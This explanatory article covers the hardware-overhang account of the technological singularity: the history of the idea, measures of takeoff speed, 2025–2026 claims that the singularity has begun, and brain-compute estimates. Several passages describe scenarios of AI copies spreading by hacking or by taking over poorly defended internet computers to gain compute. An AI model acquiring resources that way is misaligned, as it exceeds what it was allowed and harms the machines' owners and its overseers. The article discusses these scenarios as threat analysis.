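# The technological singularity as a sudden jump from abundant hardware to millions of fast software minds

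## The singularity, and the version that begins with abundant hardware

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence changes the world so fast or so deeply that past trends no longer help predict what comes next. Writers disagree about what would cause it. In one account, engineers make computers faster and cheaper for decades before anyone works out how to write a program that thinks as well as a person. By then the world has far more computing power than one such program needs, so almost immediately there are millions of copies of it, or a smaller number that think very fast.

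Suppose the program needs one computer of a certain kind to think at the speed of a person. If its developers finish it when only one such computer exists, it would be a scientific sensation, but it would add only as much work as hiring one more person. If they finish the same program when a million such computers exist, it can have a million copies on its first day. The only difference is how many computers are available when the program is finished.

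(They would not be standing idle, of course, and most would belong to somebody else. Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, expect the copies to spread either because their owners buy computing time or by "other means, e.g. hacking".)

If enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software for the first one is finished, the surplus is usually called a hardware overhang. Sandberg (2010) uses the term this way in *Why early singularities are softer* and lists three uses for the surplus: more copies, faster copies or bigger ones.

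### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, as 1/x does at zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam brought the word into print in connection with technology in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of his friend. Ulam recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point past which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The remark takes up one sentence of a long memoir and does not mention thinking machines.

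The idea of machines that design better machines came from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations sometimes omit that condition. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

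Good's intelligence explosion would need only one machine, as long as it designed machines well. He guessed that computers would eventually send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain does, but he still expected an ultraintelligent machine to need to do very many things in parallel.

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied Ulam's word to Good's idea, first in a 1983 magazine piece and then in a paper for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. In the paper, Vinge (1993) compares the event with the rise of humankind. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials much faster still would be roughly as far ahead of people as people are of animals, and Vinge concludes that existing models of the future would then be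 useless. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) kept those dates and judged the hardware side to be on track. As of October 2026, that period has not ended.

A parenthetical in the 1993 paper contains the starting point of the abundant-hardware version. Vinge grants that a human-level mind could perhaps run on a computer weaker than a brain, if we accepted a mind that was literally slow. But he thinks it much likelier that the software will be tricky to write, with many false starts, and that self-aware machines will therefore arrive only after hardware "substantially more powerful than humans' natural equipment". He does not estimate there how many such machines could run at once. Elsewhere in the paper, he calls a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster weakly superhuman, and asks whether a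 dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of doggy living, would ever add up to a human insight. His question matters for the abundant-hardware argument because the jump it describes first produces more and faster minds, not better ones.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the word differently. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, describes a future period in which technology changes so rapidly and deeply that it irreversibly transforms human life. Steady doubling drives the change, which he illustrates with lily pads on a lake. The pads double in number every few days, but look harmless while they cover less than one percent of the water. The owner leaves for a few weeks' holiday, during which seven doublings multiply the pads 128-fold, and returns to a covered lake and dead fish. The pads grew at the same rate all along,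 without a jump. Kurzweil grants that growth rates stay finite, and claims only that the changes will look like a rupture to people who have not enhanced their minds. He also writes of a "knee of the curve", where the trend becomes explosive, but an exponential curve has no such point, because where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three senses of "singularity": a loose sense (ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences), a very strict one in which speed and intelligence go to infinity, and a core sense between them, which is Good's intelligence explosion. The strict sense rests on a simple calculation. If computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and AI systems do the work, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling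 takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time there have been infinitely many doublings. Chalmers says the known laws of physics rule out the infinity, but he thinks the process could still carry speed far beyond the human level before it met a limit.

People still use the word in the loose sense. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity was already under way and that it had no single tipping point, which makes sense only if the word does not imply an abrupt break.

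### Three schools, and a version that fits none of them neatly

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that people were mashing distinct theses into "Singularity paste". He separated three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one:

- Accelerating change, which he associates with Kurzweil. The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so that the recent past understates what is coming. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, and that forecasters can therefore say fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive.
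- The event horizon, which he associates with Vinge. The core claim is that minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind. According to the strong claim, one would have to be at least as smart as those minds to know what they would do, so the future after them is absolutely unpredictable.
- The intelligence explosion, Good's idea and Yudkowsky's own. The core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that intelligence then surges until it nears physical limits.

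Yudkowsky observes that the schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. Extending today's hardware trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both of the other schools. The event-horizon school holds that nobody can forecast past that arrival, and the intelligence-explosion school holds that progress after it will no longer follow the old trend.

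The abundant-hardware version takes the smooth growth of hardware from the first school but drops the precise forecast, because the date now depends on when somebody solves the software problem. Unlike the second school, it makes a definite claim about the aftermath, since one can estimate how many minds there will be from the number of computers in existence. It is closest to the intelligence explosion, and people often run the two together, but the million copies in the opening example need only a program and a lot of computers, not self-improvement. A person could accept that millions of minds would exist on the first day and reject Good's loop, or the other way round. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, had already discussed a rapidly growing population of artificial AI researchers in 1985, and Chalmers suggests calling that a "population explosion" to distinguish it from gains in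 speed and in intelligence.

### Hardware, software and copies

Hardware here means the available computers, measured by how many calculations they can do per second. A FLOP is one elementary arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A machine that does a million billion (10^15) of these per second runs at one petaflop, the scale the largest computers had reached when Vinge gave his 2010 talk.

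Software means the algorithms, trained models and methods that turn hardware into useful thinking. In current AI systems, most of it is learned rather than written by hand. Programmers write a learning procedure, and a large computer applies it to enormous amounts of data, adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well. This is called training, and it is a large computation done once for a given model. Running the finished model is called inference. A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of text about the length of a short word. Each token takes a certain number of FLOP, so the number of tokens a copy produces per second is a rough measure of how fast it works.

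A copy is one running instance of a system, and the number of copies is at bottom a division. If H is the hardware available, in FLOP per second, and h is what one copy needs to think at human speed, then the number of copies is

N = H / h.

If H is 10^21 and h is 10^15, N is a million. These figures are made up, and most of the difficulty lies in estimating h. Vinge reports that participants at a 1992 Thinking Machines workshop on how to build a thinking machine disagreed widely about the raw computing power of a brain. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Most thought computers would match it in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the machines might be short by a factor of as much as ten billion. The shortfalls at the two extremes differ by a factor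 of ten million. If h is larger by that factor, N falls from a million copies to a tenth of one.

The division is interesting only because software is so cheap to copy. A surgeon needs two decades of schooling and then years of practice, and training a second surgeon takes just as long. With software, almost all the expense goes into the research, failed attempts and training behind the first instance, and making another only requires copying files. Each copy still needs a computer and electricity, so its labour isn't free. Salamon and Bostrom expect owners to keep adding copies until the value of what one more AI produces falls below the cost of the computation it uses.

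### The argument as four questions

To get from "computers are plentiful" to "the singularity will be abrupt", four things have to hold, one after another.

1. Does hardware run ahead of software? Vinge expected so, and Chalmers also took software to be the bigger bottleneck. If it is the other way round, the first human-level system will use about all the computing power that its makers can afford, and there will be no spare machines to fill. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, worked out what follows in each case. There is also a gloomier way for hardware to run ahead. Vinge (2005), in notes for a talk, imagined a law by which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's. A thousandfold better computer would then buy three equal steps of improvement, a millionfold better one only six, and the hardware might pile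 up with no singularity at the end of it.

2. Does the software arrive all at once? The example with the million computers assumes a program that is useless until the day it is complete. Vinge pictured something like this, with researchers who were only adjusting a few parameters when their hitherto "catatonic" model woke up. If half-finished versions are already worth running, though, people will run them, and the machines will fill with weaker systems years before the strong one appears.

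3. Can it then run in great numbers and at high speed? H in the division above is the hardware that somebody can actually get hold of and use for this purpose, which may be much less than the hardware in the world. Speed is a separate matter from numbers, since a program does not automatically think a thousand times faster when its owner gives it a thousand computers.

4. Does that produce lasting acceleration? A million extra workers on one day is a step up in the amount of thinking that gets done. After the step, progress could go on at a new and constant pace. For it to keep speeding up, the workers' results have to bring further improvements faster than those improvements become harder to find, which is where Yudkowsky's chain reaction comes in. If each improvement leads on average to 1.1 more, the process grows until something stops it. If it leads to 0.9 more, one improvement yields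 about ten in all, and then the chain dies out.

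## What it means for the change to be sudden

Writers who argue over whether the singularity will be sudden often mean different things by the word. Some ask whether progress will jump above its old trend. Others ask how long it will take to get from human-level AI to something far beyond it, whether the economy will give any warning, or whether anyone will see the change coming. Two writers can therefore agree completely about what will happen, even though one calls it gradual and the other calls it sudden.

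### Four senses of the word

A discontinuity is a jump above the earlier trend. AI Impacts, a research group that has looked for such jumps in the history of technology, measures them by the years of past progress that they equal. Suppose the best machine of some kind has been getting twice as good every two years, and then somebody unveils one that is sixteen times as good as the trend predicts for that day. Sixteen is four doublings, so the jump is worth eight years. If performance doubles every d years and the jump multiplies it by J, then

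size of the jump in years = d × log₂ J.

How sudden the change is depends heavily on what one measures. If each of the million copies does the work of one scientist, they add a tenth to the world's total, which UNESCO estimates at about ten million. If that total had been growing by 5% a year (a made-up rate), the jump would equal about two years of growth, and a billion copies would equal about 95 years. But if one counts only the AI systems that can do a scientist's work, the number goes from zero to a million, and that jump can't be expressed as years of past growth because there was none.

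Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it, and one way to judge how sudden it is is by how long it lasts. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, calls a takeoff hard if it takes minutes to days and soft if it takes perhaps many months or years, with no precise boundary between them. Sarma's "soft" therefore overlaps with Bostrom's "moderate", and an eight-month takeoff would fit both. According to Fortune (2026), Kurzweil expected human-level AI around 2029 and expected people and computers essentially to merge around 2045. The sixteen years between those dates fall between Bostrom's moderate and slow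 categories.

Sarma argues that the length of a takeoff matters in practice, because in a soft takeoff people may have time to intervene if the first systems have serious design flaws. He also points out that takeoff speed is how fast the AI systems become more intelligent, not how fast the world visibly changes. This leads him to the odd conclusion that a hard takeoff would disrupt the world less than a soft one if the designers got the systems' goals right, because more intelligent systems would act with more insight and precision. That is a very large assumption, since nobody may know beforehand whether the goals are right, and a hard takeoff leaves little time to find out. The distinction between the two speeds is still useful, because an enormous change inside the data centres could go unnoticed outside them for some time.

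In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that anyone could check against economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Even the four-year doubling would require growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy grows now.

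Two invented economies show how the test works. Both start at 100. The first grows by 3% a year for three years, to 109, and then doubles to about 219 in the fourth. It also more than doubles over the four years, but it doesn't meet the test's requirement that a four-year doubling be complete before the one-year doubling starts. The second grows by 19% a year for four years, to 200, and then doubles to 400 in the fifth. Its inhabitants see several years of unprecedented growth before the one-year doubling begins.

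Surprise, unlike the other three, depends on the observer. The less likely people thought an event was, the more it surprises them. If they gave it probability p, information theory measures their surprise as log₂(1/p) bits, so an event they gave a one in two chance carries one bit, and an event they gave a one in a thousand chance carries about ten. A total solar eclipse is abrupt but doesn't surprise people who have read the forecast. Kurzweil's pond owner, on the other hand, was shocked on returning home, although the lily pads had grown at a constant rate all summer. The developers of a secret AI system might expect a breakthrough for months, while it surprises everyone else when they learn of it from the news.

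How sudden the change seems can also depend on the observer's speed. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a society of software minds running on faster and faster computers. If everything in it sped up uniformly, including the inhabitants' thoughts, it isn't clear that they would feel any explosion. To people outside, events in that society would become too fast to follow. For a while they could record what happened and study the recordings in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind.

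### Three curves

Which of these senses apply depends partly on the shape of the growth curve. The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and grows along three curves.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 7.5 | 3.7 | 16 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | no finite value | 8 |

The exponential y = 2^(t/4) doubles every four years from any starting date, so no date on the curve differs from any other. On a chart that covers ten doublings, the line stays below a tenth of the chart's height until about the seventh doubling and then rises steeply. On a chart that covers twenty, the line seems flat until about the seventeenth, and the earlier "bend" is in the part that looks flat. The physicist Theodore Modis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter raised this objection to Kurzweil's "knee of the curve".

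The hyperbola, y = 8/(8 − t), does have a special date, year 8. The quantity doubles whenever the time remaining until then halves, so the doublings take four years, two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many fit before year 8. Such curves arise when the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. Hutter reserves the word "singularity" for this case, an infinite change in something observable within a finite time. His example is the halving series that Chalmers also used, in which AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. Hutter remarks that if the argument is valid, Moore's law (the observation that computing power doubles about every year and a half) implies its own breakdown, through a speedup rather than the slowdown people usually expect. Like Chalmers, he thinks physics will probably prevent the infinity. But today's computers are so far from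 the physical limits that he would accept the conversion of a planet into the best possible computer as a reasonable approximation of a singularity.

The hyperbola has no jump before year 8. It even counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, because the four-year doubling ends in year 4, before the first one-year doubling starts in year 6. People in an economy on this curve would therefore have two years' clear notice before the first one-year doubling began, yet the economy would still reach infinity two years after it began.

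A hardware overhang, in its simplest form, produces the step. Nothing happens until the software is finished in year 7 of the table, when the number of copies jumps to a new level. The height of the jump depends on the hardware, through N = H/h. The step has a special date, but its height is finite, and it leaves open what happens next. If hardware keeps doubling every two years after the jump, the number of copies will too, which is no faster than hardware grew before. Someone who saw only years 0 and 7 of the table could not tell the step from the hyperbola, although the step is about to level off and the hyperbola will reach infinity a year later.

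Even a sudden jump would take some time, because the software's owners would have to find computers and start programs on them. Suppose they begin with one copy and double the number every week. After twenty weeks they have 2^20 copies, or just over a million. If the work done by computers had previously doubled every two years, twenty doublings would have taken forty years instead of less than five months. The growth would look smooth on a chart of weekly figures but like a step on a chart of yearly ones. The fact that technological progress is usually continuous therefore does not rule out a very short takeoff, since a continuous process can be over in months.

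### Apes, farms and factories

The rise of humans from apes was gradual by most of these standards. Our ancestors' brains took about three million years to roughly triple in volume, far longer than any takeoff on Bostrom's scale. Children always resembled their parents, and nobody was there to be surprised by the change. But the power that one species gained over all the others was far out of line with the earlier pace of evolution. Whether the growing brain crossed some threshold, after which small further changes made a large difference, is a separate question.

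The economist Robin Hanson describes economic history as a sequence of growth modes, long periods of roughly exponential growth, each much faster than the last. Hutter reports Hanson's figures, in which the human economy, as judged from population, doubled every 250,000 years from the Palaeolithic until the invention of farming. Farming economies doubled every 900 years, and world output has doubled about every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. Growth therefore became about 280 times faster with farming and a further 60 times faster with industry.

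If a third transition sped up growth by the same factor as one of the earlier two, the economy's doubling time would fall from fifteen years to three months (a factor of 60) or about twenty days (a factor of 280). According to Hutter, Hanson suggests that the economy might double every month or possibly every week. Doubling every week would require growth to become nearly 800 times faster, a bigger change than either earlier transition. Two transitions are very few to extrapolate from, and nothing guarantees a third. Hutter also describes a milder possibility. If computers came to dominate the economy, output might double as often as computing speed does, every year and a half to two years, which would be about a tenfold acceleration.

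A switch between growth modes is a kink rather than a step or a hyperbola, because the growth rate changes and the level doesn't. When monthly doubling begins, output is still where the old trend would have put it. A month later it has doubled, which used to take fifteen years, and after twelve months it is about four thousand times as large. Whether Christiano would call such a takeoff slow depends on how long the transition takes. A decade in which growth climbed through 10%, 20% and 50% a year would leave time for a complete four-year doubling, but a transition of a few months would not. Hanson's doubling times do not settle this, because they describe growth before and after a transition, not during it.

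The Industrial Revolution was slow by Christiano's test if we stretch the test by a factor of fifteen, so that it requires a sixty-year doubling of world output before the first fifteen-year doubling. According to rough estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, world output more than doubled between 1870 and 1913, and it did not double in as little as fifteen years until after 1950. But at the farming era's pace, the growth between 1870 and 1913 would have taken more than nine centuries. The Industrial Revolution also surprised some able observers. When Thomas Malthus published his essay on population in 1798, steam engines were already at work in British mines and mills, yet he expected population growth to keep most people poor.

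### The claim that it has already begun

In June 2025, Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity had passed the event horizon and the takeoff had started (Altman, 2025). Much of the essay explains why this feels so ordinary. People are amazed that a program can write a beautiful paragraph, but soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel. On this view, the singularity happens "bit by bit", along an exponential that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

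That describes an exponential well, but it is hard to reconcile with the announcement, because a curve that is the same everywhere has no point where a takeoff could start. Altman's account suggests that a set of feedback loops may have started. AI tools help people do AI research, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and revenue from AI pays for more data centres. He reports that some scientists already say they are two or three times as productive as before, and he imagines researchers doing a decade's work in a year or even a month. A decade's progress in one year would put the field nine years ahead of its old trend, which is a sizeable discontinuity on AI Impacts' measure, however smooth the year looked from inside. So Altman mainly denies that the singularity will be sudden in the observer's sense. He thinks living through it will probably feel impressive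 but manageable.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, that the essay tries to persuade people that everything will be fine when by default it won't be. His complaint there is about the outcome rather than the speed of the change, which could be gradual and still end badly.

Altman was still thinking of a single exponential when he said in July 2026 that the singularity was under way. Fortune quotes him as saying that he had begun to think about what comes after superintelligent AI for the first time "in like more than a decade". Elon Musk also claimed that month that the singularity had arrived.

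Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives another definition in *Import AI 480*, an issue of his newsletter. He writes that the singularity is the period in which science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results. His example is a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. An AI system completed a proof on the third day of its run, and Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, accepted it. People could then be confident that the conjecture was true before they understood why.

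This is closest to suddenness as surprise, but people can fall behind in a subject for years without anything in it shocking them. The beginning of a singularity in this sense is also hard to date. For a very long time, no scientist has been able to follow all of science, so the definition must be about people collectively, and it sets no threshold for when they have fallen behind.

Clark made the claim to a much larger public on 17 October 2026, in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok. He said that the singularity was here and that 2026 had brought convincing evidence of it, including test scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, the best score rose from 8% at the test's launch in January 2025 to 67.7% at the time of the lecture. On the mathematics test FrontierMath, the best score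 rose from 2% at its release in November 2024 to 94%. Clark calls such gains sudden and steep. They are steep, but they cannot by themselves show a jump above trend, because a new test has no earlier trend and because people design such tests around questions that existing systems get wrong.

The lecture also contains the starting point of the abundant-hardware argument. Clark said that there is one of him and that he took almost forty years to make, whereas AI researchers can appear immediately and in any number "as long as there is enough computing capacity". He asked his audience to picture a billion virtual scientists, or ten billion, working under the ten million human ones. A billion arriving at once would be the 95-year jump calculated earlier. Clark expects such a world within years, but he does not say that it will come in one leap.

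His economic forecast is tamer than the word "singularity" suggests. If AI systems can do a broad range of tasks on their own and businesses adopt them quickly, Clark said, Anthropic's modelling has the United States producing $44 trillion a year by 2030. The present figure is just over $30 trillion, according to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), a news item based on Reuters' coverage. Spread over four years, that is growth of about 10% a year. It would be extraordinary for a rich country, but a four-year doubling would take output to some $60 trillion. Even in this scenario, then, the American economy would not by 2030 have produced the boom that Christiano's test treats as the warning. (The news item also has Clark describing a singularity in which AI development outpaces human control. That is a much more alarming claim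 than his own definition, which is about understanding.)

People who doubt that such a jump has begun can still allow for one later. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference keynote by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, argues that AI will affect the world much as earlier technologies did unless there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by AI systems that improve themselves. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously, but he denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everybody out of work, because whether people can use a system for a real job depends on much more than its capability.

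In a series of lectures, Christiano (2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) now forecasts much faster gains in capability within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research. He says there could soon be billions of AI agents that outdo the best people at almost everything and think much faster. But the test for a slow takeoff that he proposed in 2018 is based on world output. If factories, regulators and customers needed several years to make use of such systems, output could still double over four years before it doubled in one, and the takeoff would count as slow.

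## The argument that late software makes the jump sharper

The step's height of 8 in the table of three curves was arbitrary. If the jump comes from running copies of the software on machines that already exist, its height depends on how much hardware has accumulated by the time the software is ready, and that amount grows every year. Someone who thinks the software is still decades away should therefore expect a higher step than someone who thinks it is nearly here. Shulman and Sandberg drew this conclusion in 2010, and it weakens the argument that slow software progress is a reason not to worry about a sudden singularity.

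### What counts as an overhang

The earlier definition of a hardware overhang follows AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018). The surplus matters only if its owners use it for AI. If the software instead arrives before the hardware is cheap, AI Impacts expects powerful AI systems to stay rare.

The formula N = H/h helps distinguish an overhang from two other ways of getting more artificial minds. If the software exists and engineers build faster chips, H grows, and the number of copies grows as fast as factories can make the chips. If programmers find a better algorithm, h falls, and the same machines can run more copies as soon as somebody installs it. In an overhang, N goes from zero to H/h as soon as there is a program, without new chips or further improvement in the algorithm.

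*Computing overhang*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, uses the term more broadly, for any case where new algorithms can exploit existing computers far more efficiently than the old ones did. Its example is a benchmark problem in production planning, which computers could solve 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. By AI Impacts' definition this was not an overhang, because planners had working programs throughout and improved them over fifteen years. The two definitions agree only when the new algorithm is the one that first makes powerful AI possible.

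Usage has drifted further since. In *Taboo compute overhang*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant reports asking friends what "hardware overhang" meant and getting different answers. The most common was that the hardware for human-level AI already exists. Another participant wanted to keep the term for the possibility that one or a few easy insights would let people build such an AI with far less computing power than today's largest training runs. Others use it to mean that developers could quickly make those training runs larger. devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, prefers AI Impacts' definition because it matches the original use. It mostly does, though the original use was somewhat broader.

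### From Yudkowsky to Bostrom

Vinge's 1993 remark already described powerful machines that lacked the right program. Yudkowsky (2008) used the phrase "hardware overhang" in *Hard Takeoff*, a blog post about the ways in which AI progress might jump. He thought self-improvement was the most important of these, but he also imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then gains computing power by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet or renting capacity legally. Yudkowsky supposed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make the AI only ten times as fast at improving itself, which would still cut the fifty years to five.

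His other overhang was in speed. A 2008 processor ran two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, so whatever the brain does within a second must take fewer than about a hundred steps in sequence. Yudkowsky suspected that the brain does so much in parallel mainly to make up for this slowness. He thought that, with the right program, a medium-sized cluster of computers could outpace a person even with less total computing power than a brain. A reader replied under the post that this was "patently false", since the brain is a parallel machine, more like a graphics processor. The AI systems of the 2020s run on graphics processors and chips descended from them, which so far supports the reader's view, though a more sequential program may still be possible.

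Shulman and Sandberg added timing to the argument in a conference talk in Munich in October 2010. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, made the point in London the following spring. According to his slides, as reported in *Future technology* (Wood, 2011), every year in which the AI algorithm remains unsolved adds to the overhang, so the first AI will probably run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needs, with an internet full of further computers to take over. Tallinn had also argued that a sudden takeoff does not depend on the shape of the curve of technological progress, because it only requires computers to become better than people at writing software. That may be so, but the overhang he describes does depend on the curve. If hardware stopped improving, another year without the algorithm would add much less to it.

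Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, called the surplus hardware a "computing overhang" and pointed out that copies of the first AI could soon outnumber people. Bostrom then brought the idea to its widest audience in *Superintelligence*. He treats the speed of a takeoff as the effort put into improving a system divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary written for an online reading group, he thought that recalcitrance might be very low if much else was ready and only one last insight was missing, and that a project might then grow by orders of magnitude just by buying hardware.

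A commenter in the same discussion, *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, objects that overhangs are one-off events and that developers have probably used this one up already. Nine people in a basement might gain a great deal if their program could earn or steal the money for more computers, but a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would already have bought them. The objection counts somewhat against the idea of a small group overtaking the world, but less against the overhang itself, because a large project can own a million computers and still have no program worth running on them.

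### Shulman and Sandberg's premises

The 2010 argument starts from an older one, which Sandberg calls the "hardware argument" and attributes to the roboticist Hans Moravec, to Solomonoff and to the futurist James Martin. In *Why early singularities are softer*, his blog post about the talk, it runs as follows:

1. Moore's law will produce cheap processors of human-level power by, for instance, 2040.
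2. Cheap processors of that power will lead to human-level AI within thirty years.
3. Human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion.
4. There will therefore be an intelligence explosion by 2070.

The abstract of the published paper gives different dates. In it, Shulman and Sandberg attribute versions of the argument to Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge. These versions allow two decades for the software instead of three, and their conclusion is that human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060. The dates are compatible, since both accounts require the hardware by about 2040, but the argument in the abstract ends with the arrival of human-level AI, while the one in the blog post ends with the explosion that follows.

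Sandberg found the first premise pretty plausible and the third moderately so. Critics usually attack the second, and he sympathized with them a good deal. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and twenty times as many people worked in computer science, but AI had not become correspondingly more intelligent. More hardware had clearly helped with chess, computer vision and text processing, but better software had often brought the bigger improvement. He suspected that AI depends on rare insights that have to come one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten, despite doing the same total amount of work.

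(The years since have been kinder to hardware. Much of the progress after 2010 came from neural networks, which keep improving as developers train them with more computation.)

Shulman and Sandberg add a conditional argument that does not depend on the hardware argument being right. If hardware was the obstacle, researchers would have had a workable design before they could afford to run it, and they would have switched it on as soon as they could. Sandberg pictured a project using the future equivalent of Google's servers or of Sequoia, a supercomputer that IBM was then building for an American weapons laboratory. Such a project would have little computing power left for a second copy. The number of minds would at first grow only as fast as the hardware, which Sandberg expected to follow Moore's law or whatever succeeds it.

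If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps improving after it passes the human level. Once the last conceptual problem is solved, the program's owners can therefore run many copies immediately. Sandberg concluded that an optimist about software should expect an early and fairly gradual singularity, while a pessimist should expect a late and very sharp one.

The hardware-limited half of this argument is weaker today because it assumes that making a mind and running one take about the same hardware. With today's methods, training a large model takes vastly more computation than running one copy of it, so a company with barely enough hardware to train a system may be able to run many copies of it on the same machines. devrandom estimates that the hardware for training a human-level system of the present kind could run millions of instances at once. In that case, a singularity could begin with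 many minds even if software never lagged behind hardware.

### What fifteen years' delay would do

Suppose that the hardware on sale for a given sum doubles in power every d years, and that the software arrives L years after that sum first bought enough for one mind. The same money then buys enough for

2^(L/d) minds.

The often-repeated factor of a thousand comes from a doubling time of eighteen months, which gives ten doublings in fifteen years, and 2^10 is 1,024.

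Prices no longer fall that fast. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that computing speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, fifteen years bring six doublings, and the surplus is a factor of 64 rather than 1,024.

| Software late by | Minds for the price of one, doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 2.5 years |
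|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 | 4 |
| 10 years | 102 | 16 |
| 15 years | 1,024 | 64 |
| 30 years | about 1 million | 4,096 |

Total hardware also grows with spending. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold by Nvidia was doubling every ten months, because customers were buying far more chips as well as better ones. Fifteen years at that pace would be eighteen doublings, a factor of about 260,000. But spending can't grow so much faster than the economy for fifteen years, so a realistic growth factor for the world's total hardware is somewhere between 64 and 260,000.

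Under the measure of discontinuity introduced earlier, a jump by a factor J has a size of d × log₂ J years. The formula gives J as 2^(L/d), so the size of the jump is L. Software that is fifteen years late therefore causes a fifteen-year jump, compared with the growth there would have been if it had come on time, no matter how fast hardware improves.

Two imaginary worlds with the same computers show why. In both, a certain budget buys enough hardware for one mind in 2030, and the hardware it buys doubles every eighteen months. The first world has the software in 2030, so the same budget runs one mind that year, four in 2033, 64 in 2039 and 1,024 in 2045. The second world doesn't have the software until 2045, when it goes from none to 1,024 overnight. Ignoring whatever the early minds did to improve themselves or their hardware, this only brings the second world level with the first, which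 has had artificial minds for fifteen years. The danger of delay is that the second world gets its first 1,024 minds without years of experience with one, four or sixteen.

### How much computing a brain does

We need an estimate of h to know when the delay begins. Moravec (1998), in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, started with the retina, because existing programs could already detect edges and movement in images, as the retina does. He judged that matching it would take about a billion instructions per second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, which gave him an estimate of 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s, and he was about right. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a video game graphics card that went on sale for $1,599 in 2022, does about 0.8 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

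Another method is to count the signals between neurons. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, a hundred signals per second and five bits per signal. He rounded the product, 2.5 × 10^17, to 10^17 operations per second. He took this and Moravec's figure as the ends of a range, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

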